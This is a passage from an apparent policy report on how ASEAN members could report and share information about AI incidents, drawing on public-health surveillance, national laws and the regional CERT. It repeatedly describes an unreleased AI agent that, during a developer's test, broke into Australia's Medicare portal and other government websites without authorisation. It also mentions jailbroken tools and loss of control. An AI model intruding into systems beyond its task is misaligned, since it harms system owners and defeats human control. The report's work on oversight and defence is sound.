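The American rules could still change. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a court ruling. States have continued to legislate. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts Illinois alongside California and New York as states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI, including incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November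 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law to be put into practice, and argued that California's choices would affect AI governance in other countries. In Europe, the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and left the duty to report frontier incidents in place.

### A common form, and what public databases miss

Reports made under these laws are hard to combine because the laws differ. To address this, the OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the date, the kind and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. Only some of the criteria are mandatory, and governments can add their own. The framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline, so it can make two countries' reports comparable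 only once both countries have reports.

Before OpenAI's email in the Medicare case, Services Australia could at best have used such a form to describe an unexplained intrusion. It could not have named the model, the task or the developer. A regional form for states without frontier developers would therefore need to accept "unknown" for those fields and let the developer fill them in later.

The OECD runs a second, similarly named scheme, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which developers voluntarily describe how they manage risk. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether a company uses incident reports, including those that other organisations share. The answers describe general practices and don't warn of particular incidents.

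Public databases track incidents without waiting for governments. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes reports from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find events in the news. Both help readers learn what kinds of harm occur, and anyone can check the articles behind an entry.

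Both databases are limited because they depend on published reports. Neither could have added the Medicare breach from the news until Albanese announced it, 97 days after it happened. Near misses and failures inside a company rarely reach the press. Coverage probably also favours events described in English and countries with many technology reporters. A database may list no incidents for Laos because none happened, or because nobody there recognised one and wrote about it.

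Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. The Australian case could count as one because a single developer's agents were responsible, as four because the agents visited four bodies' websites, or as three if the editor accepts OpenAI's view of the Institute of Health and Welfare. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues studied this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), using more than 750 incidents and two independent classification systems. They found that some incident patterns are inherently ambiguous and that uncertainty about the cause, severity and technology involved is unavoidable. Several of them work on the database, so they know its records well but are also assessing their own project. A rise in the annual total could therefore come from more harm, more press coverage or a change in how editors divide events.

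## What ASEAN and its members have agreed on AI incidents

ASEAN has published guidance on AI incidents, created a safety network and signed a digital economy treaty that covers AI. It also has a cybersecurity channel that could carry some AI alerts. None of these is known to require members to tell each other about AI incidents. Vietnam has gone furthest at the national level, with a law that requires companies to report serious incidents to Vietnamese authorities.

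### The Expanded Guide on generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* is the regional text that deals most directly with incidents. ASEAN's digital ministers approved it in January 2025, according to Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn's *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). ASEAN wrote the guide for policymakers who deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, computer code and other content. It has no legal force and makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting.

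Section 3.4 of the guide describes an incident as an episode in which a system causes harm "of sufficient severity", but sets no threshold. Near misses seem to fall outside this description. If an AI agent tried to break into a health ministry's server and failed, officials could reasonably conclude they had no incident to report. The guide treats weaknesses found before any harm occurs as a separate matter, called vulnerability reporting.

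Under the guide, reporting normally begins inside a company, where staff need a procedure and someone to tell. The company then informs outsiders "when required or needed". The examples given are regulators, users, customers and other firms in the supply chain, but not other governments. ASEAN also recommends matching the amount of reporting to the severity of the incident, and taking account of existing rules on data and cybersecurity breaches so that companies don't have to report the same event several times.

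Section 3.4 makes one proposal for ASEAN itself, to create a "common understanding" of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents. Members could borrow terms from cybersecurity and the OECD. Of the five steps in disease reporting, this would help with classification but not with notification or sharing. It would still be worth doing, since the Mekong countries could not build their malaria database until they had agreed on what to count. It should also be fairly quick, because ASEAN could adopt parts of the common reporting framework that the OECD published a month after the ministers approved the guide.

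Two other recommendations in the guide come closer to information sharing. One is for developers to give deployers standard information about their models, which ASEAN compares to a food label. A hospital could then at least tell investigators which model its software used. The other is for cybersecurity authorities, AI safety institutes and companies to exchange case studies and information about methods of attack. These exchanges could help members prepare, but they would not alert members to an incident in progress.

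The guide treats frontier risks as a subject "for future consideration" because the most advanced models were not yet widespread in Southeast Asia. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that reasoning. In one, a model that OpenAI was still testing broke into the portal of Australia's Medicare agency, although the agency had not adopted the model. A country can be exposed to a frontier model as soon as the model can reach the country's computers over the internet.

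### Whether ASEAN AI Safe is working

ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. It lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and supporting the development of safeguards. The list does not mention exchanging incident reports, although members could do so as part of sharing knowledge.

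The network is meant to support ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance and the senior officials responsible for digital policy. The leaders left the operating rules and the funding model to their digital ministers. Malaysia, which had proposed the network, was to coordinate the next steps and bring the ministers a formal proposal.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) forecast that the network's headquarters would open in Malaysia in early 2026, once ministers had endorsed Malaysia's proposal at their January meeting. A secretariat would run the network, and a Governing Council of senior officials from the member states would set its direction.

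The ministers endorsed the declaration in January, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The leaders had already adopted the declaration three months earlier. It is unclear whether the ministers also approved a budget and operating rules.

Six months later the network still did not formally exist. On 18 July 2026 the Secretary-General told a meeting in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). No later announcement of its opening has come to light, nor have any staff numbers, budget or operating rules. Malaysia set aside money for the network in its 2025 budget, but MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI* (2024) does not give the amount.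 The RM10 million in that announcement was for Malaysia's own National AI Office.

For now, a government can't rely on ASEAN AI Safe to pass on an urgent AI alert. A delay of some months is minor compared with ACPHEED's, and the network has a simpler design, with one host country instead of three. But opening an office in Bangkok did not get ACPHEED working, so the choice of Kuala Lumpur is weak evidence that the network will be working soon.

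### The digital economy agreement

Unlike the guide and the declaration, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which members signed in November 2026, is legally binding. Official descriptions of the agreement present AI as a subject for cooperation. Kao told the Shanghai meeting that it covers cooperation on emerging technologies "with particular focus on AI". ASEAN's leaders listed AI in the same way in their May 2026 statement, alongside electronic payments, digital identity, cybersecurity and cross-border data flows.

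A binding treaty can contain clauses that require very little. For example, a government could meet a promise to "cooperate" on AI by sending an official to a workshop. To create a reporting duty, members would need to specify which events count, who must report them, to whom and by when. The official descriptions include no such terms for AI incidents.

The agreement could still help indirectly. Investigating an AI incident may require one country to send server logs to another. These logs can contain personal data, and common rules on data flows might make sending them easier. Malaysia also expects the agreement to support the safety network. MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) links the two through their shared aim of cooperating on safe and secure AI systems.

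The agreement also shows that ASEAN's governments were willing to accept binding digital rules when they expected a large economic return. Kao put the region's digital economy at more than $300 billion in 2025 and cited a projection of $2 trillion by 2030. Incident reporting offers no comparable gain and may embarrass the government or company that reports, so the agreement is only weak evidence that members would accept a binding duty to report.

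### Vietnam's reporting duty

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law defines a serious incident as an event in the operation of an AI system that causes or risks causing significant harm to interests such as life, health, property or cybersecurity. Because this definition includes the risk of harm, it can cover some near misses that the ASEAN guide would leave out.

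| Who | Duty after a serious incident |
|---|---|
| Developers and providers | Urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and notify the authorities |
| Deployers and users | Record the incident, report it promptly and help to resolve it |

A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Reports go through a national online portal for AI. The law itself uses words such as "promptly" rather than setting a deadline in hours or days, and it leaves the detailed procedure to government regulations. New York's law will give developers 72 hours.

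Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have extra time to comply. Those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027, and others have until 1 March 2027. They can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm. A low number of reports in the first year will be weak evidence that the systems are safe, because many will still be in their grace period.

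The law also applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, and foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country. This gives Vietnamese officials someone to question when a product sold there goes wrong. It is less clear, and still untested, whether they could use the law in a case like the Medicare breach. If an American company tested an unreleased model in the United States and the model broke into a server in Hanoi, the company could argue that it had carried out no AI activity in Vietnam, while Vietnam would argue that the break-in happened on its territory.

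Under Vietnam's incident rules, companies report to the Vietnamese authorities, but those authorities don't have to pass the information on to Laos or Cambodia, even if the same product is in use there.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the other members

Malaysia may become the next member with a reporting duty. The government opened a draft AI governance bill to public consultation in 2026 and aimed to complete it by the end of the year, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The bill would create a Central AI Authority, whose tasks would include developing ways of reporting incidents and taking part in international technical cooperation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026).

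The authority's proposed powers also include coordinating technical fact-finding after an AI incident and issuing directions to reduce risk, according to the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). Those powers matter because a report often leaves out what officials most need to know. However, the proposals don't yet create a duty to report with a threshold and a deadline. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said incident reporting was one of the mechanisms the government was exploring and would help the authorities follow up cases and spot patterns, according to Bernama. The bill would exempt personal use and systems used solely for defence or national security, so it wouldn't cover some of the most sensitive incidents.

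Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks for AI in general, but its ministers have been the region's clearest advocates of international incident reporting. On 24 September 2026, the day the Medicare breach became public, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How called for countries to agree on reporting incidents and sharing information about serious failures. He also wanted them to agree on ways to evaluate models and on when extra safeguards should apply. Tan sought "enough common ground around a few practical things" rather than identical national laws, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026).

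At the United Nations a few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore had also joined more than 20 countries in backing Finland and Norway's call to control frontier models.

Singapore made these proposals at a business forum and at the United Nations, not in ASEAN. It takes over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines for 2027 and could raise them there. The plans it announced in June 2026 for its term as chair were mainly about wider use of AI, shared tools for firms and easier movement of data (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). But Singapore announced these plans before the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were known, and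 its priorities may have changed since.

The other large members have relied on drafts and guidance. Thailand consulted on draft principles for an AI law in 2025, Indonesia issued a ministerial circular on AI ethics in 2023, and legislators in the Philippines have introduced several AI bills. None of the three is known to have imposed a general duty to report AI incidents, and neither is Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

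Governments without AI rules may be able to use older laws. ASEAN's *Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) lists members' laws on data protection and on critical information infrastructure (the computer systems that essential services such as power and health care depend on). The table combines that list with the AI rules described above.

| Member | Duty to report AI incidents | Critical infrastructure rules | Data protection law |
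|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | In force, with transition periods | In force | In force |
| Malaysia | Under consideration for a 2026 bill | In force | In force |
| Singapore | None known; voluntary frameworks | In force | In force |
| Thailand | None known; draft principles | In force | In force |
| Indonesia | None known; ethics circular | In force | In force |
| Brunei | None known | In force | In force |
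| Philippines | None known; bills in Congress | Bill pending | In force |
| Laos | None known | Draft | In force |
| Cambodia | None known | Draft | Draft |
| Myanmar | None known | Not listed | Not listed |
| Timor-Leste | None known | Not listed | Not listed |

ASEAN's list has no entries for Myanmar and Timor-Leste, though they may have such laws, and some of the drafts may have passed since officials compiled the list. Even so, the members with the weakest health laboratories also tend to have the fewest legal tools for finding out about an AI incident.

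Older laws also leave gaps. A data protection law may not apply to a breach like Medicare's, which apparently exposed no personal records. A critical infrastructure law mainly places duties on the organisations that run the systems, such as power companies or hospitals, and they may not know that an intruder was an AI model.

### The ASEAN Regional CERT

ASEAN's closest equivalent to a working channel for AI alerts is its Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which opened a physical facility in Singapore in October 2024. Each national CERT handles cyberattacks in its own country. The regional team is meant to link them so they can exchange information about threats, coordinate in a crisis and train staff.

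In the earlier example of files copied from a hospital network in Laos, the Lao CERT could send the regional team the internet addresses the intruder used and a description of the method. The regional team would pass these to the other members, and technicians in Thailand could search their own records for the same signs. If they found any, the two countries would know they had probably suffered the same attack, though not necessarily that an AI model was behind it.

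How well the exchange works in practice is uncertain. ASEAN's strategy, published in April 2026, presents both the team and its information-sharing mechanism as fully established. A month later the leaders welcomed only "progress in operationalising" them. The strategy also calls for stronger mechanisms that could support real-time sharing during a crisis, which suggests that members can't yet count on it. No published figures show how many alerts the team has passed on, how quickly, or which members sent them.

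The available figures cover training and completed projects. A Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials by July 2025, and a centre in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials. ASEAN counts 17 of the 19 initiatives in its previous cybersecurity strategy as complete, including the regional team and the information exchange. Initiatives like these two are complete once the mechanism exists, so the count doesn't show whether anyone has used it. Counts of health training courses have the same weakness.

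According to the strategy, differences in definitions, communication protocols and procedures can hinder the response to a cyber incident. It proposes joint exercises, a regional store of threat information and a best-practice framework for incident response. It also suggests setting up contacts with technology companies before a crisis, which might have kept OpenAI's Medicare warning from going to a public inbox.

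The team has an organisational advantage over the health bodies as a channel for reporting AI incidents. The council that wrote the cybersecurity strategy works under ASEAN's digital ministers, and ASEAN AI Safe will support senior officials in the same sector, so the two should be able to work together without an agreement between separate parts of ASEAN.

But a CERT can handle only some AI incidents. Its staff look for intrusions, stolen data and malicious software. If a chatbot gave patients in several countries the same dangerous advice about a medicine, they would have no intrusion to find. The strategy's discussion of AI mainly covers attackers and defenders who use it, and generative tools that people have tricked into ignoring their safeguards. An agent that breaks into a system during a developer's test, with no human attacker, doesn't fit neatly into either category, although a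 CERT could still respond to the break-in.

### How wide the AI gap is

No index measures the members' ability to handle AI incidents the way the health scores do for outbreaks, but a few indicators give a rough picture.

One measure is whether a country has an AI safety institute, a public body with the technical skill to test advanced models. Singapore designated one in 2024. Malaysia announced its own, MY-AISafe, when it launched its national AI action plan for 2026–2030. GovInsider reports that MY-AISafe will advise regulators and organisations on evaluating and reducing risks. An institute's existence doesn't show what it can do, just as countries earned points in health assessments for publishing a plan whether or not anyone could carry it out. The number of staff able to evaluate a frontier model would be a better measure, but there are no comparable figures for the eleven members.

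Computing capacity is another indicator. ASEAN's leaders acknowledged a "sovereign compute gap" in May 2026, meaning that members lack enough computing power of their own. They also welcomed the first high-performance computing facility that all members can share, which provides 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. Their statement doesn't specify how precise those calculations are, which makes a large difference. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1 petaflop in typical AI work and about 0.067 petaflops at the high precision that scientific simulations often need:

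- At AI precision: 4.2 ÷ 1 = about 4 chips
- At high precision: 4.2 ÷ 0.067 = about 63 chips

Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a model. The shared facility could help researchers from a poorer member state test a small model that anyone can download, but it can't match the developers' computing power.

To investigate an incident involving a model that a foreign company keeps on its own servers, a government would need the company's logs. The legal power to demand them matters more than extra computing power, which would do little to help. Vietnam has a law that covers foreign providers operating in the country, and Malaysia is considering an authority that could coordinate fact-finding. The other ASEAN members would mostly have to use general laws, ask the developer's home country for help, or hope that the company cooperates. Even Australia, a rich country with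 its own AI safety institute, could not get OpenAI's chief executive to appear before its parliament.

### The argument over voluntary commitments

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that it lets every member take part. MyDIGITAL Corporation describes ASEAN AI Safe as "inclusive by design" because it allows for members' different stages of development. If ASEAN began with a binding duty to report, Laos or Timor-Leste might have to choose between accepting an obligation it could not meet and staying out. Under voluntary rules, they can receive warnings and training immediately and start reporting as they gain staff. Tan similarly argues for common ground without identical laws. Voluntary rules also suit ASEAN because it decides by consensus.

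Critics can reply that nobody can check whether members are keeping such commitments. ASEAN has no agreed threshold for an AI incident, no deadline for reporting one, and no count of how many members report. As with outbreaks, neighbours could not tell what a government's silence meant. The commitments also give cautious officials no legal cover for sharing information, just as Vietnam's provincial health officers had none.

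The critics are right about the present texts, but the problem isn't that the rules are voluntary. No member would have to accept a legal duty for the regional CERT to publish how many alerts it receives and how long it takes to pass them on. Supporters have the better argument about where to start, since a binding duty would do little for a country that can't detect incidents.

Both sides of this argument focus on what governments promise one another, although the developer often has the information first. ASEAN's guide and its safety network place no duty on OpenAI or any other company. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not be allowed to dictate how AI is developed and governed (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). Members could try to place duties on companies through national laws like Vietnam's,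 or by negotiating jointly with the companies and their host countries.

Malaysia has begun to look for support from one of those countries, China. In Manila it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Chinese developers make many of the best models that anyone can download, so an arrangement for China's authorities to warn ASEAN about faults in those models would be valuable. But most of the incidents made public in 2026 involved American companies, and ASEAN would need a separate arrangement to hear about those.

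## Which lessons carry over to AI incidents, and which do not

There appears to be no published proposal to use ASEAN's health channels as a model for reporting AI incidents. The closest regional plan is the Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment*, which suggests that Southeast Asia's six largest economies harmonise how they classify AI risks and respond to incidents. This plan would leave out Laos, Cambodia and the other members with the least capacity. Applying the health lessons to AI is therefore an inference, and each lesson depends on a condition that held for disease but may not hold for AI.

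### The case for a public health model

Some researchers and commentators outside ASEAN want AI governance to borrow from public health in general. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a hotline between two capitals suited nuclear weapons because a handful of states held them in known places, whereas AI spreads more like a disease. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September.

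Others want to borrow particular methods. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends epidemiology as a guide because AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size and cause harm that people report unevenly. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, favour adverse event reporting, in which companies, front-line workers and the public tell a regulator about harm from a medicine or device. They expect it to reveal risks that pre-release tests can't find.

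In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most careful trial of the public health approach. They studied driverless cars in California, where companies must report every collision during testing. Much as health agencies did during COVID-19, they sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". They did this once with the mandatory reports and once with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news. The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. A regional centre that scanned the news for AI incidents, as the ABVC does for outbreaks, would probably get a similarly poor picture.

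Abraham and colleagues still favour the approach, provided that experts who know the technology interpret the data. In their second case, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), good surveillance would have identified the problem without giving anyone the means to stop it. Users had copied the software thousands of times before any regulator acted, so nobody could recall it. By contrast, when one of Uber's driverless cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended testing immediately, and regulators knew which company to call.

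### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

A health ministry can take a sample from a patient, but it has no such access to a model on a foreign company's servers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". For most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. But they may not see the harm itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the later effects of an agent's actions can be invisible to the companies that deploy it or supply its computing power. A developer may have a strange log entry while a hospital has a sick patient, and neither has enough evidence alone.

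An outbreak usually starts in one place, which gives other countries some time to prepare, but a faulty model update can reach users in all eleven members within the same hour. Closing a border would do nothing, and a warning is useful mainly because it tells countries what to look for. However, poorer members can rely more directly on tests done elsewhere. If Singapore finds a fault in a model, the result applies to the same version in Laos, whereas a disease may behave differently in another population.

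AI also has no counterpart to WHO or the IHR. No global office collects AI alerts, asks governments to verify news stories or warns other countries when a government stays silent. ASEAN's health channels could be informal partly because every member already had a focal point and a legal duty to notify WHO, and an AI channel would have no such system behind it.

Finally, a report of an AI incident can itself do harm. Explaining how an agent broke into a server could help criminals attack others with the same weakness, whereas telling neighbours about a case of influenza doesn't help the virus. A report may also contain trade secrets, and Gailmard and colleagues note that companies already use trade secrecy to shield information that regulators need. A 2025 commentary from the think tank ISIS Malaysia, *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks*, warned that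 an ASEAN network would have to address intellectual property and data sharing. One solution is to send every member a short alert and share the technical details only with the people who need them to fix the problem.

### Fast informal alerts can work before a treaty

ASEAN's EOC Network used WhatsApp to tell every member within a day about Thailand's first case of clade Ib mpox. Lao and Thai officials investigated bird flu together without a written agreement. Both efforts depended on an official who had the information, knew whom to contact and felt free to do so.

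ASEAN could meet much of this condition for AI quickly. Each member could name an office to receive alerts, probably its national CERT or digital ministry. WHO's *Sharing International Health Regulations information* says that each of its focal points must be "an institution, not an individual", so a contact should remain in place when an official changes jobs. Members would not need a treaty to do this. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly says that international organisations can prepare and activate crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus.

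But an informal network can only pass on what its members know. During the 83 days before OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, Australian officials had nothing to pass on. The lesson carries over to incidents that somebody in the region notices, but hardly at all to those that appear only in a developer's logs. Inviting developers' safety teams into the network would help, although a company could still choose to say nothing.

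### Common definitions come before pooled data

In the Mekong network, neighbouring provinces filled in the same form but counted different things, so nobody could compare their figures. Pooling data works only if members agree on a definition of what to count and apply it the same way.

AI doesn't meet this condition yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident require actual harm. There has been some convergence, such as New York amending its law to adopt California's definition of a critical safety incident. The paper argues that definitions matter more than categories. Researchers can classify the same incident in several ways for different purposes, but conflicting definitions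 cause friction because definitions determine who has to report.

Other industries have incident definitions that are precise and still include near misses. American aircraft operators must report an engine failure if parts inside a turbine break and debris escapes anywhere except through the exhaust, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). An inspector can check this without deciding how close the passengers came to harm. A comparable AI rule might cover any AI agent entering a computer system without permission. Such a rule would have covered the Medicare breach, even though nobody was injured.

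This lesson applies to statistics more than to alerts. Health officials send an alert before they know the cause of an outbreak, and AI officials would also need to warn others before agreeing on how to classify an incident.

### Weak reporters need help and a broker

Cambodia's neighbours doubted its pneumonia reports because its clinics diagnosed it from symptoms. Liverani and colleagues proposed a broker to check and complete such data. A broker can work if it can get the missing information and helps with the step where a country is weak.

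The first part is achievable for AI. Laos could contribute without being able to test a frontier model, because people discover many faults just by noticing something odd. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those services had far better monitoring than a provincial hospital does, so human reports would probably matter even more in Laos. Simple help could be useful, such as teaching hospital staff to record which AI product they used and giving them a contact who speaks Lao.

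A broker between ASEAN members would have no power over a company in California or Hangzhou. It could translate reports and notice when two countries have the same problem, but it would have to ask the developer for the cause. The Regional CERT could do some of this work for intrusions. ASEAN AI Safe might handle other incidents once it opens, although its published functions don't include access to developers' records.

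Even a broker with limited powers could prevent duplication. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that reports of AI incidents in American health care were fragmented and inconsistent because there was no common framework. It recommends a federated system, in which separate organisations collect reports under shared rules. That would suit ASEAN, whose members would be reluctant to hand their reporting to a central agency.

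### Reporting must not be punished

Peru lost $790 million after it reported cholera, while more African countries reported meningitis once reporting could bring them vaccine. Open reporting depends on whether those who know of a problem would lose little by disclosing it and risk more by hiding it.

Protecting those who report promptly is more complicated for AI because a developer, unlike Peru with cholera, may have caused the harm it reports by building the model that failed. Protecting a company for reporting promptly can't excuse it from responsibility for injuries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them. Companies are unlikely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and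 Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. Gailmard and colleagues would make reporting mandatory only for a narrow group of severe events and voluntary for the rest, since a broad or vague duty could overwhelm officials with poor reports.

The earlier model of a government's choice can be applied to a developer. Reporting is worthwhile when R + qP > (1 − q)L. Collecting the terms with q gives the threshold directly:

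q > (L − R) ÷ (L + P)

For a developer, L is the cost of lost sales, lawsuits and bad publicity, and R is what it gains by reporting, such as technical help. P is the extra penalty for hiding the incident, and q is the chance that somebody else discovers it. The host state, where the developer is based, faces a similar choice about whether to warn other governments if it learns of an incident. It may want to protect an important company or avoid revealing a weakness that its own agencies have not fixed. The numbers in the table are invented.

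| Who decides, and under what conditions | L | R | P | Report if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, starting point | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Developer, larger fine for concealment | 100 | 5 | 200 | 0.32 |
| Developer, some legal protection for prompt reports | 60 | 5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Host state, starting point | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Host state, useful reports from ASEAN in return | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.17 |

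Fines and legal protection both lower the developer's threshold, but neither would be enough if the only evidence were in its own logs and q were 0.1. A developer can also fix a fault quietly, which makes discovery even less likely, whereas a government can rarely end an outbreak without anyone noticing. Raising q would require outside inspection of logs or protection for employees who speak up. Laos alone could hardly impose a large fine on a foreign company, but all eleven members enforcing the same rule would have the leverage of a market of about 684 million people.

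The most effective change in dealing with the host state is to offer it something in return. ASEAN has hundreds of millions of potential users whose languages developers may test less thoroughly than English, so its members could find faults that American or Chinese officials want to know about.

The model doesn't explain why OpenAI told Australia about a breach that no Australian had noticed, when q was presumably low. The company may have valued its reputation for openness, or feared that the breach would come out later.

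### Joint action needs triggers and money agreed in advance

ACPHEED's three offices had no clear rule for when to act, and ASEAN's shared COVID-19 vaccine took 13 months to reach Cambodia. To act together quickly, members need to agree beforehand on what starts the response and who pays for it.

ASEAN has no agreed triggers for AI, but researchers have begun to test some. Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three needed no international response. Some events would trigger coordination before anyone had confirmed harm, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the IHR, under which countries report even a single case of smallpox straight to WHO.

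The criteria worked well for sudden events, such as a cyber-espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool, but less well for harm that builds up slowly. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single day or conversation marks the start of such a problem, so a rule designed for events would be triggered either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when the rate rises above an agreed level. Health ministries already use routine case counts in a similar way to spot an unusual rise in dengue.

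The criteria also excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Under health rules, by contrast, an unknown cause is one of the reasons to assess an outbreak. Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* recommends covering cases where AI's involvement is only suspected. ASEAN would do well to follow that advice, because its members will often be unable to confirm AI's role themselves.

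Money should be less of an obstacle than it was for vaccines. The developer normally corrects its own model, so ASEAN has no scarce product to buy. ASEAN would need to pay for on-call staff, translators and a few technical investigators. These costs are modest but continuous, and donors to the Mekong health programmes have tended to stop funding that kind of cost. ASEAN AI Safe has no known budget that could cover them.

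### One incident under three designs

A hypothetical case shows how these lessons interact. A foreign developer updates a model that hospitals in Singapore, Vietnam and Laos use through local apps. After the update, the model sometimes recommends too high a dose of a children's medicine. The example assumes that:

- Six hours after the update, a pharmacist in Singapore catches a wrong dose. The hospital tells the government and the company that supplied the app.
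- On the same day, one child in Vietnam and one in Laos receive an overdose and recover. Their doctors blame human error.
- The developer learns of the complaint through the app supplier, confirms the fault on day 8 and corrects the model everywhere on day 10.
- Once warned, Vietnam can search its hospital records within a week. Laos can't do so without help, unless someone tells it which clinic to check.

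The three designs work as follows:

- **Informal network:** Singapore's contact messages the other two within 24 hours. Nobody has to follow up.
- **Standard form and neutral broker:** Singapore files a form on the first day and marks the cause "unknown". The broker spends two days checking and translating it, sends it out on day 3 and helps Laos search.
- **Binding duty on developers:** The developer has 72 hours after confirming the fault to tell every government whose hospitals use the model, and it must name those hospitals. A full report is due 60 days later. Governments have no duty to tell one another.

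| Design | After 24 hours | After 15 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal network | All three governments know that the app may give wrong doses | Vietnam has found its case; Laos has not | Laos still doesn't know about its patient, and only the developer is sure of the cause |
| Form and broker | Singapore and the broker know | All three know about the near miss and both overdoses | All three have comparable records, but only the developer is sure of the cause |
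| Binding duty | Only Singapore knows | All three have the developer's notice, and Vietnam and Laos have found their cases | All three have a full report on the cause |

The informal network protects patients soonest. Vietnam could tell its hospitals to stop using the app on day 2, eight days before the developer fixes the model. The broker is slightly slower but helps Laos much more. The legal duty produces the best information, but the notice arrives on day 11, a day after the fix. It would help Laos find its patient and understand what happened, but it would not prevent any overdoses in this case.

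These results depend on the pharmacist having noticed the wrong dose. If nobody in Singapore had, the informal network and the broker would have had nothing to pass on, and all three governments would have depended on the developer to find the fault. The Medicare breach was that kind of incident. The duty would also fail if the developer didn't know where people were using its model. For example, if the Lao clinic's app came from a Thai company, the developer's records might show only a Thai customer. A workable duty would therefore have to cover deployers too. If anyone could download the model, the developer would have no complete list of users and could not correct their copies.

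ASEAN could combine several designs. An informal warning could go out on the first day, a broker could help the countries that struggle to follow it up, and a later report, required by law, could give the cause. The European Commission's template already allows for reports in stages, according to Sidhu and colleagues, with the likely cause given at first and the definite one in a final report. However, Laos has few specialists, so separate forms and contacts for each channel could serve it worse than one simple system.

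### Cyber, nuclear and aviation models

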